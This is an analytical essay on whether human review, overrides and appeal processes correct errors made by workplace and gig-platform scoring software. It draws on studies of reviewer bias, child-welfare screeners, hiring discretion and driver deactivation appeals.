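The example has only 30 missed cases among 9,245 unflagged workers, so a single sample would need about 880 workers to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 30 minutes each, those reviews would take 440 hours, more than reviewing all the flags. Auditing 75 unflagged workers a month would take only 37.5 hours a month and raise the four reviewers' workload from 79 to 86 percent of capacity. Over a year, the resulting 900 audits would also have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed case. If reviewers found three, the employer could conclude that between 0.1 and 1 percent of unflagged workers are missed cases, which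 is imprecise but enough to show whether the problem is minor or large.

Random audits subject people to scrutiny that nothing in their work has prompted. An employer could promise to use the results only to correct the system, never to discipline the workers sampled. It then could not discipline the few it found to be below standard, but workers would have less reason to fear the audit or hide problems from the reviewer.

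## Does human review or override catch the system's errors?

Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell a false flag from a correct one. Many employers rely on that ability. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard the output even when it is right. To see what each does, take the earlier example of 755 flags, of which 270 are correct and 485 false. If reviewers uphold a share h of the correct flags and a share w of the false ones, then

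share of upheld flags that are wrong = 485w ÷ (485w + 270h).

| Reviewer | Correct flags upheld | False flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 270 (100%) | 485 (100%) | 64% |
| Tosses a coin | 135 (50%) | about 243 (50%) | 64% |
| Tells them apart fairly well | 243 (90%) | 194 (40%) | 44% |

Reviewers make the flags more reliable only if they reject a larger share of the false flags than of the correct ones. A high reversal rate is not evidence that they do, because a reviewer who decided by coin toss would reverse half of all flags. This would spare half of the wrongly flagged workers, but the employer could do the same by deleting half the flags at random.

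### Professionals who treated good and bad advice alike

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals follow a discriminatory system less often than a fair one. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

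The researchers then trained software to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less so. A "fair" version left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. 460 of them had no advice, 474 had advice from the fair software and 477 had advice from the generic software. All of them saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and those with advice also saw the software's grades. The researchers told those with advice which version they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

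The professionals chose the applicant the software graded higher only about 55 percent of the time, even when the two applicants' grades were two steps apart. They were no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias, in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

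The generic software still changed who got chosen. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair software that preference disappeared, and with the generic software it became a preference for men. The generic software also led them to disfavour Italians. Advice that raises one person's chance of being chosen from 50 to 55 percent has little effect on any one pair, but if it keeps favouring the same group, the effect shows up in the totals.

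Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred Italians, or women, chose them more often, and the fair software did not weaken that link. German professionals remained biased against Italians even when the software's advice ignored nationality. Because the professionals were free to disagree with the software, a bias that its designers had removed still affected their choices.

Nor did the disagreements improve the results:

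| Average result of chosen applicants | Professionals' own choices | If they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, generic software | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 |
| Banking, fair software | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic software | 59.9 sums | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair software | 59.9 sums | 61.2 |

Professionals without advice averaged 109.1 points and 59.1 sums, which was not significantly different from choosing at random. The software's lead may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants and had no separate group to test it on.

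The experiment also gave the professionals little chance to catch mistakes. The researchers deliberately limited the software to characteristics the professionals could also see, so neither had evidence of an applicant's arithmetic skill beyond a short profile. When software flags a warehouse worker, a manager can check a maintenance log or ask the worker what happened, so the results are a warning about reviewers who have only the software's information.

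EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer who regards the software's ranking as company policy may not see a discriminatory score as an error. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

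Asking reviewers how carefully they check the software is unlikely to reveal the problem. Professionals rated the two versions as about equally fair, although they knew which one they were using. Gaudeul and colleagues also found no significant relation between how much people said they relied on the software and how often they followed it.

### Advice that breaks a tie

People followed advice much more closely in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, who recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Participants had four minutes per job to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these had names and club memberships that suggested they were white, and the other two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth was unqualified and was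 included to check that participants were paying attention.

Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that participants picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
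| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The 74 percent came from running résumés through three real language models, so that level of bias is realistic. The 26 percent represents the same level of bias in the opposite direction.

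Participants who thought the software's advice was poor did not reliably resist its influence. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly white candidates than they were without advice. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference, though most participants had little.

These figures probably overstate how readily reviewers would accept a mistake. The four candidates were about equally good, so choosing a recommended one was never a bad decision, and participants who used the advice only to break a tie would appear to defer to it completely. Participants also received a flat fee, so they earned no more for choosing well.

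Even so, the experiment resembles workplace review in one important way. Each recommendation was defensible by itself, and the bias was visible only in the pattern. Similarly, a workplace system can flag one group too often while every individual flag looks plausible. This bias is hard for a manager to see when reviewing one flag at a time, so catching it takes someone who compares flags across the whole workforce.

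Evidence also suggests that people can reduce a system's bias. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation made the lists fairer. Recruiters and software together produced the fairest lists. The comparison measured the gender balance of lists, not whether anyone caught a wrong judgement about a particular candidate.

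### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence that people catch individual errors comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline's screeners, who decide which calls lead to an investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, which the screener could cancel only with a supervisor's approval.

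The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into some scores, for example by recording a family's history as zero. The researchers calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score screeners had seen.

The screeners were good at noticing risks that the score understated. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60 percent of cases for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the other cases in that range. The later investigations supported their judgement, since more than half of the understated cases they sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other cases in that range.

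They were worse at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked mandatory and 57 percent of those marked by mistake, so they rejected 34 percent of all marks and 43 percent of the false ones. Unless false marks were very common, they must also have rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. If reviewers in the example of 755 flags upheld 66 percent of the correct flags and 57 percent of the false ones, 61 percent of the upheld flags would still be wrong, compared with 64 percent before review.

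That comparison is a little unfair to the screeners. The displayed score was often only slightly off, so some families marked by mistake may still have needed a visit. The county also didn't expect screeners to follow the score every time, because it measured only part of what they had to consider.

A screener may worry more about leaving a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit, and a manager may likewise worry more about excusing a poor worker than about upholding a false flag. Reviewers who are good at finding cases the system missed therefore won't necessarily be good at clearing people it wrongly flagged.

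The three groups of decision-makers worked under very different conditions:

| | Information beyond the software's advice | Experience | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | A short profile, on which the software based its advice | Professionals, but in an unfamiliar task | Free to choose |
| Wilson and colleagues | Résumés of about equal quality | Mostly little hiring experience | Free to choose |
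| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call itself and the correct records | Had learned to screen calls without a score | Free to choose, except that cancelling a mandatory investigation needed approval |

The screeners had less authority than the others, so authority can't explain their success. Access to information is the likelier explanation, because a screener could still find a family's history in the county's records when the score left it out. De-Arteaga and colleagues also stress that these staff had practised reading the records before the software was introduced, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study can't separate these causes, because nobody varied them one at a time.

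Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of question they face. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person such as a pilot or doctor could in principle find out the truth. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as who will do well on a course. Deciding whether a conveyor stopped for eight minutes is a diagnosis, so a reviewer has a good chance of getting it right but may not bother to check. If the question is whether a worker will improve next year, the reviewer has to make a forecast and may feel sure of it without good reason.

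### Why overrides can make results worse

A reviewer assesses the cases they are given, but a manager with a general power to override also chooses which results to replace, and may do so for good or bad reasons.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines managers' hiring choices at 15 firms that were filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25 percent longer, after adjusting for differences between locations and over time. Longer stays matter in this job because the median worker left after 99 days.

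The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job, and divided the total by the most exceptions that the manager could have made:

exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ maximum possible.

Here Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one red. The red applicant was hired over seven greens and five yellows, which makes 12 exceptions. Hiring four reds would have made 60, the maximum, so the exception rate is 20 percent. The actual average rate was 22 percent.

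Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. Among the roughly one-quarter of hires with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions went with higher productivity, which could have made up for the shorter stays.

Their explanation starts from what a manager wants. If a is an applicant's value to the firm and b is whatever else draws the manager to the applicant, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression, the manager's satisfaction with the hire is

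(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where k is the weight on the second part. Take one applicant with a value of 100 and no special appeal, and another with a value of 90 and an appeal of 40. A manager with k at 0.1 scores them 90 and 85 and hires the first. A manager with k at 0.3 scores them 70 and 75 and hires the second, who is worse for the firm.

Managers also learn things from interviews that the test misses, so some exceptions are right. Good information and bias both lead to more exceptions, so only the results of the exceptions, not their number, can show which is at work. Suppose a manager makes 100 exceptions. In 35 of them, the manager knows something the test missed, and the firm gains 30 days of service each time, or 1,050 days. In the other 65, the manager relies on a mistaken impression, and the firm loses 20 days each time, or 1,300 days. The manager has corrected 35 of the test's mistakes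 and can describe each one, but the firm has lost 250 days overall.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers saw who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The firms also didn't randomly assign managers to make many or few exceptions. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) summarises the study as finding that test scores identify longer-serving workers better than managers' discretion does. That slightly overstates the result, because the study compared managers who used their discretion more with those who used it less, and included no managers without discretion in the comparison.

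An employer could get firmer evidence by randomly choosing which overrides take effect, at least for low-stakes results such as an offer of training, and comparing how workers fared when the override stood with how they fared when the software's result stood. Random choice would be indefensible for warnings and dismissals. For those, the employer could have someone other than the manager investigate a random sample of overrides without knowing which result the manager proposed and which the software did.

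The lesson from hiring may also apply only partly to discipline. A manager who hires a poorly rated applicant is predicting how that person will perform, while one who cancels a warning because the scanner was broken is correcting a factual error. The second kind of override is more likely to be right, and anyone with the repair log can check it. An employer could therefore give managers broad authority to correct facts but require a second opinion when an override rests on a general impression of the worker.

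### Managers who stand between workers and the software

People can also soften a system's judgement in less visible ways than overriding a score. Welcman and Zalmanson (2025), in *The Shock Absorbers of Algorithmic Management*, studied an on-demand public transport service whose drivers are employees, not gig workers. The software's emphasis on efficiency conflicted with the realities of the job in four areas: the allocation and pace of work, communication, the organisation of work, and performance assessment. Managers and operators shielded drivers from the pressure, interpreted instructions that the software didn't explain, and put drivers' evaluations in context.

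Welcman and Zalmanson argue that this mediation is necessary infrastructure and that employers should invest in it as well as in the algorithms. A manager who knows that the road was closed interprets a late arrival differently. A case study is a good way to discover that managers use such knowledge, but it can't establish how often their account was more accurate than the software's.

Informal protection also does less than a formal override to get faults fixed. If a manager quietly ignores a bad score, one driver escapes the consequence, but the score stays in the data and the fault that produced it may go unrepaired. A driver with a less sympathetic manager will suffer from the same fault. Recording an override with a reason would help both drivers, because the employer could search the reasons for recurring faults.

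### When review is only symbolic

In a case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that Uber hadn't shown its human review of account closures to be much more than symbolic. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software detected what looked like fraud. It argued that the decisions were not purely automated because members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. But the company hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

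The court thus considered what the human reviewer was able to contribute, not just whether one was involved. Its reasoning is consistent with the evidence from Allegheny County, where screeners had relevant training and information besides the score. But a court can judge a review process without knowing how many errors it catches. Even expert reviewers who interview every worker could uphold most false flags, and only a count of their mistakes would reveal this.

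### Conditions that an employer can test

Of the conditions that might make review work, access to independent evidence has the strongest support, though that support comes from the Allegheny screeners, who could consult records that the faulty score had misread, and not from an experiment. The two experiments fit the same explanation, since their participants had little to check the advice against, but neither varied how much evidence participants had. An employer could test this by attaching the maintenance log to a random half of its cases and comparing how many false flags reviewers catch in each half.

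The evidence that reviewers need enough time is a little more direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on automated advice when they were under time pressure or their tasks were complex, and the recruiters whom NERDS studied produced fairer lists when they deliberated more. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, to match real recruiters' habits, but didn't test whether allowing five minutes would change the results. An employer can't determine from these studies how many minutes a disciplinary case needs.

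Reviewers can't correct errors without the authority to reverse a result, but the experiment with 1,411 professionals suggests that authority isn't enough. The participants could reject any recommendation, yet they didn't reject bad ones more often than good ones. Formal authority may also make little difference if reviewers are unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines, as the interviewees were. The Allegheny screeners overruled about a third of the mandatory marks even though each reversal needed approval, so a modest barrier doesn't stop reviewers altogether. It is unknown whether the screeners would have caught more false marks without the approval requirement.

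Reviewers could record a first judgement before they see the score, so that the score can't sway that judgement. None of these studies tested this directly. Participants in the résumé experiment made their first choices without advice, but about different candidates, and they still followed the advice later. The NERDS finding points the other way, since the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. However, those recruiters were looking for new candidates, not judging someone the software had flagged.

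A blind first judgement is also hard to arrange. If reviewers see only flagged workers, they know before opening a file that the software flagged the worker. Mixing in the 75 unflagged workers a month from the random audits described earlier would help only slightly, because 91 percent of the resulting 830 cases would still be flagged. Reviewers could at least make that first judgement without seeing how severe the score was.

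Training against bias has weak experimental support. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before reading the résumés. They were up to 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Accountability looks more promising, as De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

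An employer can find out whether any of these conditions makes a difference by planting cases with known answers in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they get right. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted false flags, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 percent.

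The same method can compare two review procedures. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 60 percent, an employer needs roughly 100 planted false flags under each procedure. If there are only four reviewers, each should use both procedures on randomly chosen cases, because otherwise one unusually careful reviewer could determine the result.

The planted cases should include correct flags as well as false ones, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every flag would get a perfect score. The ratio of correct to false flags should stay at its usual level, given the evidence from the galaxy experiment that an uneven mix changes people's accuracy. The cases should be fictional or long closed, so that no worker's job depends on a test of the reviewer.

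## What does an appeal channel need in order to correct errors?

Reviewers rely on what is in the file, and a worker who appeals can add what is missing, such as a conveyor stoppage. But an appeal process corrects an error only if the worker appeals, and many wrongly flagged workers never do.

Suppose each of the 755 flags from the earlier example leads to a written warning. Of the 485 workers with false flags, 97 appeal and 58 win. Of the 270 with correct flags, 27 appeal and 3 win. The appeal panel reverses 61 of the 124 warnings it examines, an overturn rate of 49 percent. Its correction rate, the share of all wrong decisions it reverses, is 58 out of 485, or 12 percent.

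The correction rate is the product of two numbers:

correction rate = share of wronged workers who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

Here the correction rate is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percent. A perfect panel would raise it only to 20 percent, because four in five of the wronged workers never appealed. If all the wronged workers had appealed with equally strong cases, the existing panel would have corrected 60 percent of the undeserved warnings. After the actual appeals, 427 of the 694 remaining warnings are undeserved, or 62 percent, which is only slightly below the 64 percent before anyone appealed.

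### Why the overturn rate is a poor guide

The overturn rate depends on who appeals, how the panel decides and how many of the original flags were wrong. Very different processes can therefore produce similar rates:

| Situation | Wrongly flagged workers | Rightly flagged workers | Overturn rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 97 of 485 appeal, 58 win | 27 of 270 appeal, 3 win | 49% | 12% |
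| Appealing is so hard that only people with overwhelming proof try | 20 of 485 appeal, 18 win | 2 of 270 appeal, none win | 82% | 4% |
| The panel rejects almost everything | 97 of 485 appeal, 5 win | 27 of 270 appeal, 1 wins | 5% | 1% |
| The software makes few mistakes and everyone appeals | 30 of 30 appeal, 24 win | 270 of 270 appeal, 8 win | 11% | 80% |

An employer that claims its software is accurate because its overturn rate is 5 percent could be wrong, and so could one that claims its appeals work because its rate is 82 percent.

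To estimate the correction rate, the employer has to check the flags that nobody appealed. In the example, 388 of these 631 flags are false, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 61 false flags. Someone outside the panel also has to re-examine the failed appeals, because 39 of those workers had been wrongly flagged.

### From notice to remedy

Workers can contest a decision only if they know it was made. On work platforms the most serious decision is deactivation, the suspension or closing of a worker's account. Futurism reports a survey by the advocacy group ACRE in which 85 percent of deactivated drivers had received no prior warning, though they found out when the app locked them out. Milder penalties can be harder to notice. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes a shopper for the grocery platform Shipt, Isabel H., who received few orders in the week after a customer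 gave her one star. An appeal process that covers only deactivations would not help her. Shipt has an online form for contesting low ratings, but Human Rights Watch found it unclear how thoroughly the company investigates.

Workers need a reason they can check. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of letting illegally, and an information sheet about the AI system behind the accusation. All of them first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet listed the features that had raised their risk score, such as "Street code +3.87", which gave them nothing to confirm or deny. A warehouse worker would have the same difficulty if she were told only that her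 score was 71, but she could confirm or dispute a record that station 12 had logged her out from 2:10 to 2:38.

Shipt emailed another worker, Sandra C., in November 2020 to tell her that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots that Human Rights Watch reviewed showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, or under 2 percent. A list of the late orders would have shown whether the company's figure was wrong or covered a different period.

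A worker with a good answer to an accusation also needs evidence for it. The Texas delivery company Favor accused Lucy M. of failing to complete a delivery, and she regained her account a week later because she had photographs and location data to send. Many workers don't have such evidence, and the company often holds the only log. Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues thought innocence would be hardest to prove if they had never rented out the property. An employer can reduce this problem by producing its own records whenever a dispute depends on them, and by dropping the accusation if it has deleted them.

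Even a successful appeal may not undo the harm if the penalty takes effect before the decision. Lucy's appeal succeeded, but a week without pay put her behind on rent. An employer loses almost nothing by suspending a written warning until the panel has decided. A platform that receives a report of violence has good reason to block the driver at once, but it could still pay him while it investigates.

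Rules about which penalties workers can appeal can also shut them out. In Washington State, drivers can appeal only if their account has been blocked for at least three consecutive days, according to the Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. A driver whom the software wrongly blocked for two days every month would lose 24 days a year without ever qualifying. According to the department's *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, the agreement Uber negotiated with the Drivers Union, which represents the state's drivers in appeals, also excludes deactivations for sexual harassment, physical assault and discrimination. If a passenger's accusation alone triggers the exclusion, a driver mistaken for someone else cannot use the appeal process to correct one of the most damaging errors.

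Whoever hears the appeal needs the power to grant it and independent information of the kind that helped the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County. Human Rights Watch found that platform workers generally have to appeal through the app or by email to call-centre staff who have little authority to reverse a deactivation.

Appeals also need a deadline for the decision. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* reports Uber's claim that it resolves 99 percent of appeals within three days, but also describes an Uber Eats courier whose successful appeal took several months. His appeal may be among the other 1 percent. But "resolved" presumably includes refusals, which a company can issue quickly if nobody reads the appeals. A deadline has more force if missing it has a consequence, such as suspending the penalty until the panel decides. Safety cases would need an exception, and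 an employer with too few reviewers would have to suspend some correct penalties.

### Putting things right

A worker who wins an appeal may only get the same process run again. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Deactivation Compliant*, until 31 May 2027 the city can enforce its deactivation law for app-based workers only by checking whether a company followed certain procedures. A company could give proper notice, hand over its records and still reach the wrong conclusion.

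Getting the account back doesn't replace lost earnings either. Suppose a driver averaged $800 a week over the 12 weeks before a lockout of 111 days, or nearly 16 weeks. He lost about $12,700, or about $7,900 net if he earned $300 a week on another platform in the meantime. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps labour organisers make such estimates. Choosing the baseline is one difficulty, because if the false score had already reduced the driver's orders before the lockout, an average of his recent weeks will understate his loss.

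The last step is to correct the same error for workers who didn't appeal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller argue that letting people contest decisions helps reveal problems in a system and may reduce later disputes. That depends on someone tracing each successful appeal to its cause. Suppose one faulty scanner produced 120 of the 485 false flags, and 14 of the 58 successful appeals came from workers who had used it. If the employer cancels only those 14 warnings, the scanner's other 106 false flags stand. If it rechecks every flag from that scanner, it corrects those 106 as well. This raises the total corrected from 58 to 164, and the correction rate from 12 to 34 percent, with no additional appeals.

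The school district in Washington, DC, did something like this when it corrected all 22 teacher ratings that were too low. In Houston, the district said that correcting even one score would have meant recalculating them all. A participant in Yurrita and colleagues' study suggested stopping the system from flagging a wrongly accused person again. That would protect the person but leave the fault in place for others, and it would hide any real violation the person committed later.

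### What people want from a review

People value the option to appeal, apparently not only because it corrects errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers randomly varied six features of each system: who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether applicants got an explanation, an independent bias audit, a human evaluation from the start or a human re-review after rejection.

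| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human involved in the decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 points |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

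Job seekers valued re-review almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 percent or 30 percent of qualified applicants. The average value was 15.6 points, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3 points in either direction between the two error rates. If job seekers wanted re-review only to reverse mistakes, it should have been worth about three times as much at the higher error rate, or roughly 23 points compared with 8.

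Respondents were told only that re-review was available, not how often it succeeded, so they may have had very different ideas of what they were choosing. Even so, the result suggests that workers may welcome an appeal process that corrects very little, so employers can't treat its popularity as evidence that it works.

In interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and wanted one who would listen and try to find a solution with them. Many also asked for a third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the reviewer would know far more than they did. They thought it unfair to have to prove the system wrong, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information in an appeal. A representative might be able to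 use it, so it makes sense to give the representative the technical details and the worker a plain reason.

People may prefer human reviewers for reasons other than accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people expect a human to be easier to influence, and found the preference stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. A reviewer who is easy to influence will help workers who were flagged correctly as well as those flagged by mistake.

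These findings apply only partly to employees. Wang and colleagues' respondents were choosing between imaginary employers, and an applicant who dislikes one employer can apply to another. Yurrita and colleagues' participants faced an imaginary fine from a city, and some thought public bodies had higher ethical standards than private companies. Nine of the 21 had a background in computer science or engineering. In neither study did people have to keep working for the organisation they were challenging, so their answers were unlikely to reflect fear of retaliation. The demand for a checkable reason probably applies to employees too, because nobody can contest a factual claim without knowing what it is. The hiring experiment's ranking of features is less likely to apply to them.

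### Figures from real appeal processes

The most detailed figures come from ride-hailing in Seattle, where a 2021 ordinance gave drivers the right to challenge deactivations and the Drivers Union ran a centre to help them. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, evaluated this system using a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16, and case records from July 2021 to January 2023. They reviewed 1,420 cases, and about 80 percent of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). Half of the reinstated drivers had been suspended for more than 111 days.

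Other figures come mainly from organisations that help drivers appeal. In New York, Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* quotes the Independent Drivers Guild's claim of more than 4,000 reinstatements in a year. In Washington State, The Stand (2025) credits the Drivers Union with helping nearly 2,000 drivers return to work. Seattle's newer law covers delivery and other app-based workers, and the city's enforcement agency reports results in Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

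| Place and period | Who reports it | Workers cleared or reinstated | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, survey in 2023 | Human Rights Watch, from workers' answers | Nearly half | 40 deactivated workers, among 127 surveyed |
| Seattle ride-hailing, July 2021–January 2023 | University researchers, in Yoon-Hendricks | About 80% | Drivers whom the union assisted |
| New York ride-hailing, one year | Independent Drivers Guild, in Work-Bites | More than 4,000 | Roughly 4,400 cases, if this is 90% as claimed |
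| Washington State ride-hailing, one year | Drivers Union, in The Stand | Nearly 2,000 | Not given |
| Seattle app-based work, January 2025–March 2026 | Seattle Office of Labor Standards | More than 30 | 249 workers who asked about the law |

The 80 and 90 percent figures are overturn rates, with the weaknesses described above, and they leave out drivers who never sought help. Lyft objected that the Seattle study left out the other ways drivers could ask for a review. Uber couldn't confirm the New York total and said it might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. The city's figures don't give an overturn rate, since many of the 249 may have wanted only information. The agency also made companies repeat the deactivation process properly in more than 20 cases, but didn't say how those cases turned out.

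A reinstatement doesn't always mean that the company made a mistake. More than half of the Seattle cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original document. Some were real errors, including false findings in automated background checks. But when a driver gets his account back by renewing an expired licence, the original flag was correct. Sandra C. got her account back after taking the Shipt course three times, which would count as a reinstatement even though nobody had corrected the lateness figure.

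The Seattle researchers also found that the companies deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. That is plausible, but the pattern could also come from differences in which drivers sought the union's help.

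Human Rights Watch has a better denominator because it asked about everyone in its survey who had been deactivated, not only those who appealed. It took the result as a sign of a high error rate. The survey can't establish the rate, because it included only 40 such people, wasn't a random sample and wasn't checked against company records, but it does make it hard to believe that wrongful deactivations are rare.

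### Why wronged workers don't appeal

More than a third of the deactivated workers in the Texas survey could not work out how to appeal. A lawsuit from April 2026 alleges that Uber gave California drivers no process for challenging deactivations, although state law requires one (Kutner, 2026, *Uber Flouted Prop 22 With Lack Of Appeals Process, Suit Says*).

Others decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. Sandra C. thought the course would be easier than contesting the email, and the Meituan rider Chen Mingqiang considered complaints useless. A worker who weighs up the decision will appeal only if

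w × B > c + r × H,

where w is her chance of winning, B the benefit of winning, c the cost of preparing the appeal, r the chance of retaliation and H the harm it would do. Suppose removing a warning is worth $300 to her, she has a 60 percent chance of success, and preparing the case takes $60 worth of her time. The expected benefit is $180, so she should appeal. But if she sees a 5 percent chance that her manager will respond with worse shifts that cost her $3,000, the expected cost rises to $210 and she keeps quiet. The chance of retaliation doesn't have to be high, or even real, to stop her.

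There is some evidence that complaints can hurt the employees who file them. Klaas and DeNisi (1989) found that employees received lower performance ratings after filing grievances. Supervisors may have been retaliating, but a dispute can also damage a worker's performance, and people whose performance is already slipping may file more grievances. When software calculates the score from scanner data, a supervisor has less room to punish someone through the rating, but can still assign worse shifts or refuse to excuse a stoppage.

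More recent evidence is about fear, not retaliation itself. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 workers, and 65 were "fearful" or "very fearful" of deactivation. Yoon-Hendricks quotes the Seattle researchers' finding that this anxiety led drivers to underreport unsafe conditions. A driver who won't report an assault may well hesitate to contest a rating, although the researchers didn't test that.

Fear should deter appeals against warnings more than appeals against dismissals, because a dismissed worker has less to lose, so false warnings will tend to stay on file. At JFK8, a worker might appeal only the last of three false incidents, which is another reason to recheck the earlier ones before dismissing anyone.

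### Getting more errors corrected

An employer could review every flag without waiting for an appeal. If the panel in the example examined all 755 flags and decided them as it decided the appeals, it would reverse about 290 false flags instead of 58, along with about 30 correct ones. The reviews would take the 378 hours calculated earlier, instead of 62 for the appeals alone. The panel would probably do worse without the workers' evidence, so the employer could first send each worker the specific claim and ask whether it is right. A worker can answer in a minute, whereas a formal appeal may take an evening.

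Some corrections need no reviewer. Shipt automatically drops each shopper's lowest rating. In late 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, it was also experimenting with a feature to forgive low ratings from customers who routinely failed to give reasons. Shoppers complained that dropping one rating still left them little margin, but the automatic drop helps people who would never have filled in an appeal form.

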